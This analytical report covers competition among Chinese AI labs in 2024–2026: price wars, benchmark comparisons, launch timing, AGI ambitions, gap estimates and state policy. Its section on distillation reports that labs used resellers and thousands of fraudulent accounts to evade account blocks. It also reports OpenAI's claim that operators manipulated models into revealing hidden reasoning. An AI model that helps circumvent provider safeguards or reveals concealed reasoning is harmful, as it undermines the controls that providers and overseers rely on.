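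The cuts of September and October look more like a fight between two American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. Opus 5.5 came out within hours of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Fifteen days later, Haiku 5.5 matched Luna's prices for input, output and cached input. Anthropic also halved the price of cached input for Sonnet 5.5 to 10 cents, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, according to 字母榜's *Haiku 5.5发布，Anthropic开始撒钱* (2026). In Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit from AI.

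DeepSeek's prices also suggest that China was not the only reason. After DeepSeek's August increase, V4-Flash's list price was at least 22 cents for input and 66 cents for output. OpenAI could have undercut it by charging 20 and 60 cents for its small model, but charged 10 and 50, and Anthropic felt it had to match OpenAI. These figures leave out cached input and differences in how many tokens each model needs for a task, so DeepSeek may still have been cheaper for some customers.

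"Forced" therefore overstates the effect of Chinese competition on the price cuts as a whole. Chinese competition probably made the July cut to Luna much deeper. The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic contributed more to the later cuts, and cheaper inference made all of the cuts easier to afford. American prices had also been falling quickly before Chinese models had many foreign users. Even GPT-5.6 Terra had launched at half the price of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said the two models performed roughly equally well.

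Chinese labs now compete abroad mainly with OpenAI and Anthropic for difficult, well-paid work such as programming. DeepSeek is the main competitor for cheap, high-volume work, so Zhipu and Tencent face a Chinese rival there as well as American ones. In 2024, Meta's Llama was the American open-weight model that developers most often compared with Chinese ones, and few American companies had reason to worry about losing sales to China. The new American prices may already be having an effect. In the week to 22 November, the leading Chinese models' volume on OpenRouter fell by 6.7%, while that of the leading American models rose by almost 30%, though a single week is too short to establish a trend.

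## Whose models are Chinese labs trying to beat?

Chinese labs mostly compare their models with the best American ones, but when they seem to have rushed a launch, they were responding to another Chinese lab. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best released American model.

A lab can be another lab's target, its rival, or both. A target is a lab whose results another lab tries to match, and a rival is one whose moves threaten another lab's business. In 2024 OpenAI was a target for Zhipu, which wanted GLM-4 to be as good as GPT-4. But OpenAI couldn't win over the Chinese companies and public bodies that paid Zhipu to install its models, whereas Baidu or iFlytek could.

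### The models in the comparison tables

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes the model's benchmark scores next to those of other labs' models. The table lists the other labs' models in the main comparisons for thirteen Chinese releases. It leaves out separate comparisons for small models.

| Date | New model | Chinese models compared | American and other models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
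| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | Qwen1.5 72B | Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B |
| June 2024 | GLM-4 | none | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| July 2024 | Qwen2 72B | none | Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | none | o1, o1-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models | o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B |
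| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B |
| May 2025 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | o1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 | o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax-M2 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |
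| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-VL | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |

All thirteen comparisons include at least one American model. In 2024 only DeepSeek included another Chinese lab's model, and both times it chose Alibaba's Qwen. From January 2025 on, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu always included a DeepSeek model.

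The American models that Chinese labs chose for comparison also changed. In mid-2024 DeepSeek and Alibaba compared their models with Meta's open-weight Llama. By 2026 Moonshot and Zhipu were comparing theirs with the top closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Moonshot continued this with its later models. According to the security news site CyberScoop, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but consistently beat the other models it had tested. Companies seldom advertise that they are behind, so Moonshot presumably thought being close to those two was worth boasting about. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October Moonshot's own benchmarks put K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

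Comparison tables are weak evidence of who a lab's business rivals are. Claude appears in ten of the thirteen comparisons, although Anthropic doesn't sell it in China. ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, appears in none. Labs choose comparisons that will impress readers, and coming close to GPT-5 is more impressive than beating Doubao.

### Launch dates

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China was on holiday. It claimed in the announcement that the model beat DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had released R1 nine days earlier, and its chatbot had just become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Reuters took the odd release date as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek was putting on its Chinese competitors. The timing is circumstantial evidence, but there is no obvious other reason to launch a product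 for businesses on that day.

ByteDance updated its main Doubao model on 22 January, two days after R1's release, and compared the new model's score on a mathematics competition with that of OpenAI's o1. It may have brought forward the announcement of a nearly finished model in response to R1, or it may have planned the date before it knew about R1.

Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on 20 January, the same day DeepSeek released R1, so neither release can have been a response to the other. Both labs were trying to reproduce o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. That November, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all presented reasoning models within two weeks of each other. All three had taken their goal from an American lab, and each then had reason to worry that the other two would reach it first.

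Examples of a Chinese lab moving a launch to answer an American one are harder to find. American labs launched several models in the autumn of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. But according to the commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Chinese labs released only "Flash" models, which are built for speed and low cost, from late July until Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in late October. The commentary also describes people in China asking whether the country's models were finished.

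The labs could let several American launches pass without responding. This doesn't prove that they were indifferent, since they may have had no flagship ready. In January 2025, by contrast, ByteDance and Alibaba both announced new models within nine days of R1.

The fastest documented reaction to an American release was a change in where a lab got its training data, not in its marketing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax was collecting answers from Claude to train its own model when Anthropic released a newer Claude. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model. It was evidently following Anthropic's releases closely to get better training data.

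### What lab leaders say, and to whom

Most leaders of Chinese labs say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. What they say about it depends partly on who is listening. Investors want to hear about large future markets, while researchers tend to be more interested in what doesn't work yet.

In July 2024, a journalist asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang, why the company had designed its own model structure when other Chinese companies were copying Llama's. Liang replied that copying made sense for a company that wanted to launch products quickly, "but our destination is AGI", as ChinaTalk translates it. Asked about ByteDance matching DeepSeek's price, he said "we don't really care", because selling cloud services was not the company's main goal.

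Liang measured DeepSeek against the best work abroad. He estimated that weaker model design and training methods doubled the computing power Chinese labs needed to match the international leaders' results, and that poorer use of data doubled it again, to four times as much. He thought the real gap was between original work and imitation, rather than the one or two years that people spoke of.

DeepSeek had no outside investors in 2024, so Liang had little financial reason to talk up AGI. But he needed to recruit researchers, and he said publishing original work earned the company respect and attracted people.

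By May 2026 he was speaking to investors. According to an unofficial transcript that Momentum Works translated, he said that DeepSeek's next model should first of all help the company's own staff build the following version faster, which he called the fastest route to AGI. He said AI could not yet do the research by itself but was already very useful alongside people.

The main obstacle he described was continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training. Nobody had found a method that really worked. He thought that if DeepSeek solved this first, general intelligence would follow easily. He did not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but thought progress might speed up as AI took over more of the research.

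Liang also told the investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling API access, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company. He had not mentioned such a plan in 2024. His stated goal of AGI is more credible because he gave it to both audiences and because he was willing to tell investors that nobody in the industry would earn windfall profits.

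Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first goal. He reasoned that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so a technology that could do much of that work would create an enormous industry. At Alibaba's cloud conference that September, he called AGI only a starting point and said the final goal was superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people. Alibaba was also announcing more spending on data centres, which such a large and distant goal helps to justify.

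Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, sounded less confident. At a meeting of AI researchers in Beijing in January 2026, he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at under 20%. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned at the same event that the gap might be growing. Tang was still cautious in October, when he said that China needed to catch up in advanced chips and basic AI architecture, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which identified him only as a Tsinghua University professor.

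According to Chinese media, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told employees in a letter at the end of 2025 that the company's K3 model should catch up with the world's best models in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In January 2025, ByteDance set up a research programme called Seed Edge for long-term work on AGI, and promised its researchers more time and freedom than product teams get.

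Tencent was the least hurried of the large companies, at least at first. Its founder, Pony Ma, told shareholders in May 2023 that AI was comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and that bringing out the light bulb a month earlier mattered little over such a long period. Tencent had no chatbot on the market at the time, so it had an interest in playing down the importance of being early.

MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, told TIME that the real battle was with technology giants worldwide. The message suited foreign readers, but the company's revenue also supports it. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025.

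Interest in AI that improves itself had spread beyond DeepSeek and Alibaba by 2026. According to Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, Xiaomi's Fuli Luo told policymakers and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be AI's main trend in the coming year and that there was already a practical path to it. Chow's article presents Chinese labs as only beginning to discuss the subject openly, while leading American labs had already made it a priority.

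### Learning from Chinese papers

Chinese labs learn a lot from one another because so many of them publish. Moonshot based the structure of Kimi K2 largely on DeepSeek-V3 but gave it more experts and fewer attention heads. In GLM-5, Zhipu used DeepSeek's sparse attention, which saves work on long texts by limiting attention to the most relevant earlier tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen models with GRPO, which DeepSeek published in February 2024. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the better ones more likely.

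DeepSeek borrows as well. When it released R1, it also published six small reasoning models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. In February 2025, Moonshot showed that Muon, a training method developed by the American researcher Keller Jordan and others, worked for large models. Zhipu then used it for GLM-4.5.

Direct rivals in most industries would guard such methods. In 2024, Liang thought a closed method protects a company only for a while, so DeepSeek's real advantage was a team that kept having new ideas. Researchers also enjoy seeing others build on their work. Labs with open-weight models have less to hide, since anyone can read a model's structure from the published files.

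OpenAI and Anthropic publish far less about how they build their best models. A Chinese lab that wants to match them can study a few papers and the models' answers. American companies accuse many Chinese labs of training on those answers.

### The distillation reports

Distillation is a normal technique that labs often use to make small versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use. The table lists the American companies' main accusations of 2026. An exchange is one request and its answer.

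| Accusation | Accused lab | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot | not given | from early July |

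The three campaigns Anthropic described in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. When Anthropic blocked an account, the reseller replaced it. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched some of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff.

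Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and on agents that use other software. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers by set criteria. A lab can use these grades as rewards when training its own model. DeepSeek also collected harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its models to avoid forbidden subjects.

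In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to Uren (2026), *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, Anthropic said that seven Chinese labs had run distillation campaigns. It also accused Moonshot of passing its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

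OpenAI's complaint was about hidden reasoning, the notes its models make before answering, which customers don't see. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), OpenAI says the operators manipulated the models into revealing these notes, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that the accused lab is Moonshot.

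Large-scale distillation almost certainly took place. All the counts come from companies that compete with the labs they accuse, but the counts are specific, and Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar behaviour. OpenAI had separately told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access American models, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

### How much of the progress does distillation explain?

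Anthropic says that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), which calls distillation the "core" of the development strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu.

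The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. They list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used some of the later models to update V3 and R1, but the list can't explain how it built the original R1, the model that surprised American investors.

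Distillation on the scale of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges can't replace pre-training. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, those exchanges contain about 58 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 250 times as many.

It can make a large difference later, when a lab teaches a trained model to reason, write code or use tools. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to turn ordinary Qwen and Llama models into the small reasoning models it published with R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude are 16 times that number, while DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of it. Judging by Anthropic's own figures, then, Claude probably mattered much less to DeepSeek than to MiniMax. The comparison is rough, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task and a lab can use Claude's grades differently from its answers.

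Timing also limits what Moonshot can have gained. The agencies say it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so the data could have helped only at the very end of training. The campaign OpenAI described began in the first week of July, probably too late to help K3 much but early enough to help K3.1 Pro in October.

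Moonshot replied that K3's gains came mainly from its own architecture. 佘 names several of the changes, including a new form of attention and a new mixture-of-experts design. Moonshot can't have got these by distillation, as 佘 points out, because a model's answers don't reveal how it was built. But a lab can design its own architecture and still train the model on answers from another lab's model. Moonshot's reply therefore explains why K3 learned efficiently without establishing where some of its training examples came from.

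佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro refutes the claim that Chinese labs depend entirely on distillation, since Moonshot improved its model after American labs had strengthened their defences. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim. But Moonshot could still have used answers it had collected before then, and the defences may not have worked well.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. A commentary on Huxiu criticized both sides. It argued that Anthropic had given one alarming name to three separate matters: breach of contract, fake accounts and the forwarding of users' requests. It also called the Chinese founders politically naive, because they saw themselves as entrants in a worldwide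 technical contest while their American competitors treated them as part of a national strategy.

According to the same commentary, ByteDance banned distillation because American politicians had tried for years to ban TikTok or force ByteDance to sell it. ByteDance is not among the six labs in the agencies' advisory or the six that The Next Web names. If the ban was real and effective, ByteDance built competitive models without distilling American ones, though it could spend far more on data and computing than a start-up could.

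Distillation probably saved several labs months of work on reasoning, programming and agents, but it can't account for their pre-training, architectures or low running costs.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most recent estimate puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

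This kind of gap grows each day until someone releases a better model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, or 52 days if counted to 23 October, when customers could already use the model through Moonshot's API. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Other estimates differ, mostly because they measure something else.

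| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | best open-weight model (Chinese) and best public closed model (American) | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
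| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | best Chinese and best American models | about 3% |
| Stanford's AI Index, March 2026 | best Chinese and best American models | 2.7% |

Percentage gaps are hard to interpret. China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in October. Stanford had already put it at 2.7% in March, so the two must be using different scales. In Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro scored 8% lower than Fable 5.2. A gap measured in time is easier to understand, but it also depends on which tests are used.

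*How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap is about twice as long on those with secret questions. Labs can prepare for public tests, and the questions may leak into the training data. If this pattern still holds, K3.1 Pro could be closer to six months behind on unfamiliar work. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the research institute CAICT, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly level in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

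Epoch AI and Raschka both compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, so they leave out closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's best Doubao. They also count only the models American labs have released, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between the two countries' best models is therefore probably longer than the gap between their best public ones.

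Among open-weight models, however, Chinese labs lead American ones. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo scored 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

### Do targets and rivals stay separate?

In 2024 and early 2025, Chinese labs largely treated American labs as technical targets. They followed o1 in building reasoning models and compared their scores with those of GPT-4o and Claude, but paid little attention to American labs' prices and launch dates. When DeepSeek released models, ByteDance and Alibaba hurried out their own within days.

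The market for open-weight models still works much like this. The newsletter Interconnects calls competition among these models brutal and describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" with the best closed ones. Their makers try to match the leading closed models' results, but the developers who might adopt their models are often choosing between two open ones, and the strongest open models are Chinese.

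From early 2025, other Chinese labs were trying to beat DeepSeek's models as well as American ones, while also competing with DeepSeek for clients. Zhipu, for example, compared GLM-4.5 with DeepSeek's R1 after losing clients to it.

It doesn't fit MiniMax well, because MiniMax earns most of its money abroad and competes with OpenAI and Google for the same users. It has also become less accurate for Moonshot. In July 2026, Moonshot's K3 cost about $15 per million output tokens. In October, Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison points out that this was exactly the price of GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Claude Opus 5.5. Lower running costs may have made the cut possible, but the identical prices suggest that Moonshot expected customers to compare its model with OpenAI's.

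Liang's remarks fit least well, since in 2024 he denied caring about any rival, Chinese or American. DeepSeek could take that attitude while High-Flyer paid its bills. In 2026 he told investors that sales to businesses mattered because DeepSeek might one day have to rely on them for income.

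## Does the Chinese state direct the rivalry or restrain it?

The Chinese state encourages AI companies in general, but it doesn't appear to decide which of them compete or what they charge. City and provincial governments have drawn more companies into the market by paying for local models. The central government has campaigned against price wars in other industries, but no regulator is known to have acted against AI model pricing.

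### Coordinated or a free-for-all?

Colville calls the hundred models war a battle "carefully coordinated and encouraged by the state", but Qian concludes from the filing records that the field is "a free-for-all, not a central plan".

Colville has good evidence that the state encouraged companies to develop AI. In its 2017 national AI plan, the government promised support for large internet companies that developed important AI software. In October 2023 the state-run Global Times called the creation of hundreds of models key to building China's AI infrastructure. The evidence that the state coordinated these companies is weaker, and Colville also writes that loose government supervision allowed so many of them to enter.

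China had come closer to coordinating its AI companies in 2017, when the science ministry assigned a field to each of four companies: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. In 2023 all four released general-purpose language models that did much the same things, so any official coordination by then no longer divided the work among them.

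### What the filings can and can't show

Qian combined two registers. The register of generative AI services shows who developed a model and who only deployed someone else's. Qian used the register of deep synthesis algorithms to see what the leading developers were building.

Private companies filed most of the models in every year from 2023. Among state-owned companies, China Telecom had five models and China Mobile three, while the IT group Inspur, which Qian also counts as state-owned, had seven. Universities and government bodies mostly built specialised models, such as one for legal cooperation between China and Southeast Asia. State bodies were also cautious about using models. Qian found seven customer service assistants at state-controlled banks and five medical assistants at public hospitals.

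The timing of model filings suggests that companies were reacting to one another. Filings of new models jumped about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Official review takes two to five months, so many developers had probably finished their models within a few months of R1. Filings by companies using existing models rose sooner, after about three months. China's leaders were also encouraging local governments to adopt AI faster, which may have contributed to that earlier rise, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025).

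Qian also noticed a "possibly state-coordinated" influx of developers in mid-2023. A simpler explanation is that the registration rules were new that year, so companies that already had products all had to file at about the same time.

The records are good evidence that no state company leads the field, but weaker evidence about state direction, since a private company can follow official instructions and a filing doesn't show who paid for the model. They also leave out military research and anything a company uses only internally.

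Qian's argument that most leading developers are not racing towards AGI has a similar weakness. It relies on the variety of products they file, such as virtual presenters for online shopping, but a lab may sell such products to pay for research on general models. MiniMax, for example, earned most of its money from consumer apps while training large base models. Qian concludes by describing a hybrid in which local governments compete to attract private companies, which is a more moderate view than "free-for-all".

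### What the central government does

The main national programme, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI rather than the development of the best model. It first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a detailed guideline in August 2025. The programme aims for AI devices and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026). A factory or hospital can help meet these targets with any lab's model, so the programme increases demand for AI without favouring a particular lab.

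The government also organises computing power. Its "East Data, West Computing" strategy places data centres in inland regions with more land and energy, and a national computing network shares capacity between provinces. Kong and Li think this partly makes up for China's limited access to the best chips.

Public investment funds are older than the language model boom. Singer and Sheehan report that governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, or about 1,400 in total. After 2017, officials steered this system towards AI. Because the funds were more widely spread than private investors, who concentrated on the coast, the funds could finance AI companies in places those investors ignored.

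Officials have been more direct about chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. Such an instruction helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers but hinders labs that would rather use Nvidia's chips.

The state may also want more control over model exports. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. If any limits were imposed, they did not stop Moonshot from letting anyone download Kimi K3 that summer and K3.1 Pro in November.

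Government policy has probably affected the rivalry most by keeping foreign companies out. Singer and Sheehan note that regulation and censorship shielded Chinese technology companies from their main Western competitors as they grew. American labs' refusal to sell in China later had the same effect. Chinese labs therefore compete mainly with each other at home, but this doesn't mean officials plan the competition.

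The state can restrain technology companies. Between 2020 and 2022 it stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. It became more accommodating after ChatGPT appeared. A draft rule of April 2023 would have required AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rule was milder. According to Singer and Sheehan, the leadership tends to loosen control when it thinks China is behind and tighten it when it feels strong.

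### How local governments multiply the companies

Chinese provinces and cities compete for AI companies. After the 2017 national AI plan, they wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies, each hoping to become a national centre. Developing a model that duplicates one from another province may be wasteful for the country, but the local government still gains a company, some jobs and a success to report.

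Besides the rewards for filing, several local governments give companies computing vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting computing power. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, offers 50 million yuan for a base model trained on at least 10 billion tokens, according to Qian. If the token figure is right, the requirement is very low, since DeepSeek-V3 was trained on almost 1,500 times as many tokens.

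These payments matter far more to a small company than to a leading lab. Qian compares them with the roughly $535,000 (about 3.7 million yuan) that MiniMax said it spent on rented computing to train its M1 model. The highest filing reward, 5 million yuan, would have covered that. But that reward equals less than 0.2% of Zhipu's 2025 research spending, and even Hangzhou's 50 million yuan would equal only 1.6%. Local rewards can therefore explain why China has so many registered models, but not why it has eight or more strong labs.

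Local investment funds can make a bigger difference. In March 2025 Zhipu, which is based in Beijing, announced three investments. The investors included state-backed funds or companies in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. The investments totaled about 1.8 billion yuan, more than half of Zhipu's research spending that year, and may have helped the company stay in the market long enough to list its shares.

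DeepSeek, by contrast, became the country's best-known lab without an obvious state sponsor. In INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution*, Weiru Chen, a professor at the business school CEIBS, credits Hangzhou's success partly to a local government that is "responsive but not meddling". He also mentions Zhejiang University's alumni networks and a lively community of young professionals.

The subsidies haven't spread the industry evenly. Five provincial-level regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for more than 80% of the models in Qian's data. They have the most skilled people and can also afford the highest rewards, so it is hard to tell how many of the companies behind these models would have settled there without the rewards.

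Xi Jinping criticised this kind of duplication at a conference on cities in July 2025. He complained that officials always proposed the same few things, such as AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should really be developing them. *PRC elites voice AI-skepticism*, an article from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, quotes the remark.

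The AI Plus guideline followed a month later. It is compatible with the remark, since a province can use AI in its factories and hospitals without paying for its own models. The remark had no visible effect on filings. The national register grew by about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Many of these are minor services, so the number of labs training large models may have changed differently.

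### The campaign against involution

Involution (*neijuan*) is the Chinese term for competition so intense that the competitors gain little from it. Ming Liao, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, applied the word to AI in the INSEAD discussion. He doubted that China needed so many language models, but thought the companies that survived could be very strong abroad.

The government's campaign against involution has concentrated on industries other than AI. In 2025 officials called in carmakers, solar manufacturers and food delivery platforms to discuss price cutting. *Beijing Tells Carmakers to Curb Price Wars, Strengthen Overseas Compliance* (Yu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three regulators told carmakers to avoid sharp price swings in foreign markets. Regulators are not known to have given Chinese AI labs a similar warning about their low prices abroad.

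The Pricing Law of 1998 forbids companies to sell goods or services below cost in order to drive out competitors. A draft amendment of July 2025 set out clearer standards for recognising such sales. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids online platforms to make their merchants sell below cost. That rule was a response to disputes between platforms and merchants, and it doesn't apply to a lab that sets a low price for its own model.

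On 10 September 2026 the state planning agency and the market regulator issued a notice explaining how to calculate "cost". Officials should normally use the company's own cost of making the product. If they can't work that out, they should use the industry average and allow prices somewhat below it (Xinhua, *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products*, 2026). The notice covers important industrial products, and *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars* (Yu, 2026) also describes it as a way to judge manufacturers.

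The choice between the two measures would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose one lab can serve a million tokens for 1 yuan and two others need 4 yuan each, so the average cost is 3 yuan. If the efficient lab charges 2 yuan, it could look like an offender when judged by the industry average, even though it makes a profit of 1 yuan per million tokens. DeepSeek, with its large profit margin, is roughly in the efficient lab's position.

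Zhipu, which sold cloud access at a loss in the second half of 2024, would have been a better candidate for investigation, as would any company that gave a model away. Even then, a regulator would have had to show that the company meant to drive out competitors. The regulator would also have had to decide whether the cost of a token includes a share of research and training costs.

Ten days after the notice, Shu Wei, a vice minister at the market regulator, promised to investigate the costs and inspect the prices of companies that cut prices maliciously. Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026) also mentions stricter rules for internet platforms. Shu did not mention language models in the reported remarks.

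The regulator has come closest to the AI companies in its meeting with seven platforms during the 2026 Lunar New Year giveaways, which concerned promotions to consumers, not the price of tokens. The price cuts of May and June 2026 went ahead publicly during the campaign, and Jiang reported in June that analysts expected more cuts.

The most likely reason for officials to leave model prices alone is that cheap models help AI Plus. Low token prices make AI affordable for every other industry, whereas low car prices hurt a large manufacturing industry that the state wants to protect. Kong and Li list aggressive pricing among the strengths of China's AI sector because it makes experiments cheaper for start-ups and city governments. *People's Daily Online*, a Party outlet, also approved, describing the price war in July 2024 as a test of companies' ability to innovate.

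Model prices also have little to do with the falling factory prices that worry economic officials. Xinhua linked the September notice to those prices, which had fallen in July and risen slightly in August. Low model prices had also become a less urgent problem by September, because DeepSeek had already raised its prices on its own.

### What official texts say about AGI

The Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the Communist Party, is the most senior body to have mentioned AGI. In the official summary of its meeting on 28 April 2023, it called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, creating an environment that encourages innovation, and preventing risks. The Chinese term can mean artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. The meeting was about the economy and took place five months after ChatGPT's release, so the leaders may have meant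 only systems like ChatGPT. The summary named no project, budget or deadline.

Later statements by top leaders were mostly about practical uses. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session to promote innovation, industrial development and applications, according to Li Shenglong's *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics*. He also told officials to "face up to gaps", which suggests that catching up technically was still a goal.

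The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, matters more in practice than a sentence from a meeting, because ministries and provinces base their own plans on it. The AI passage that Yang (2026) quotes in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* is about deepening AI Plus and using China's data, industries and large market to raise productivity. The Party's recommendations for the plan, published in October 2025, also named frontier industries to develop. Kong and Li list AI for robots and other machines, quantum computing, brain-computer interfaces and 6G, but not AGI.

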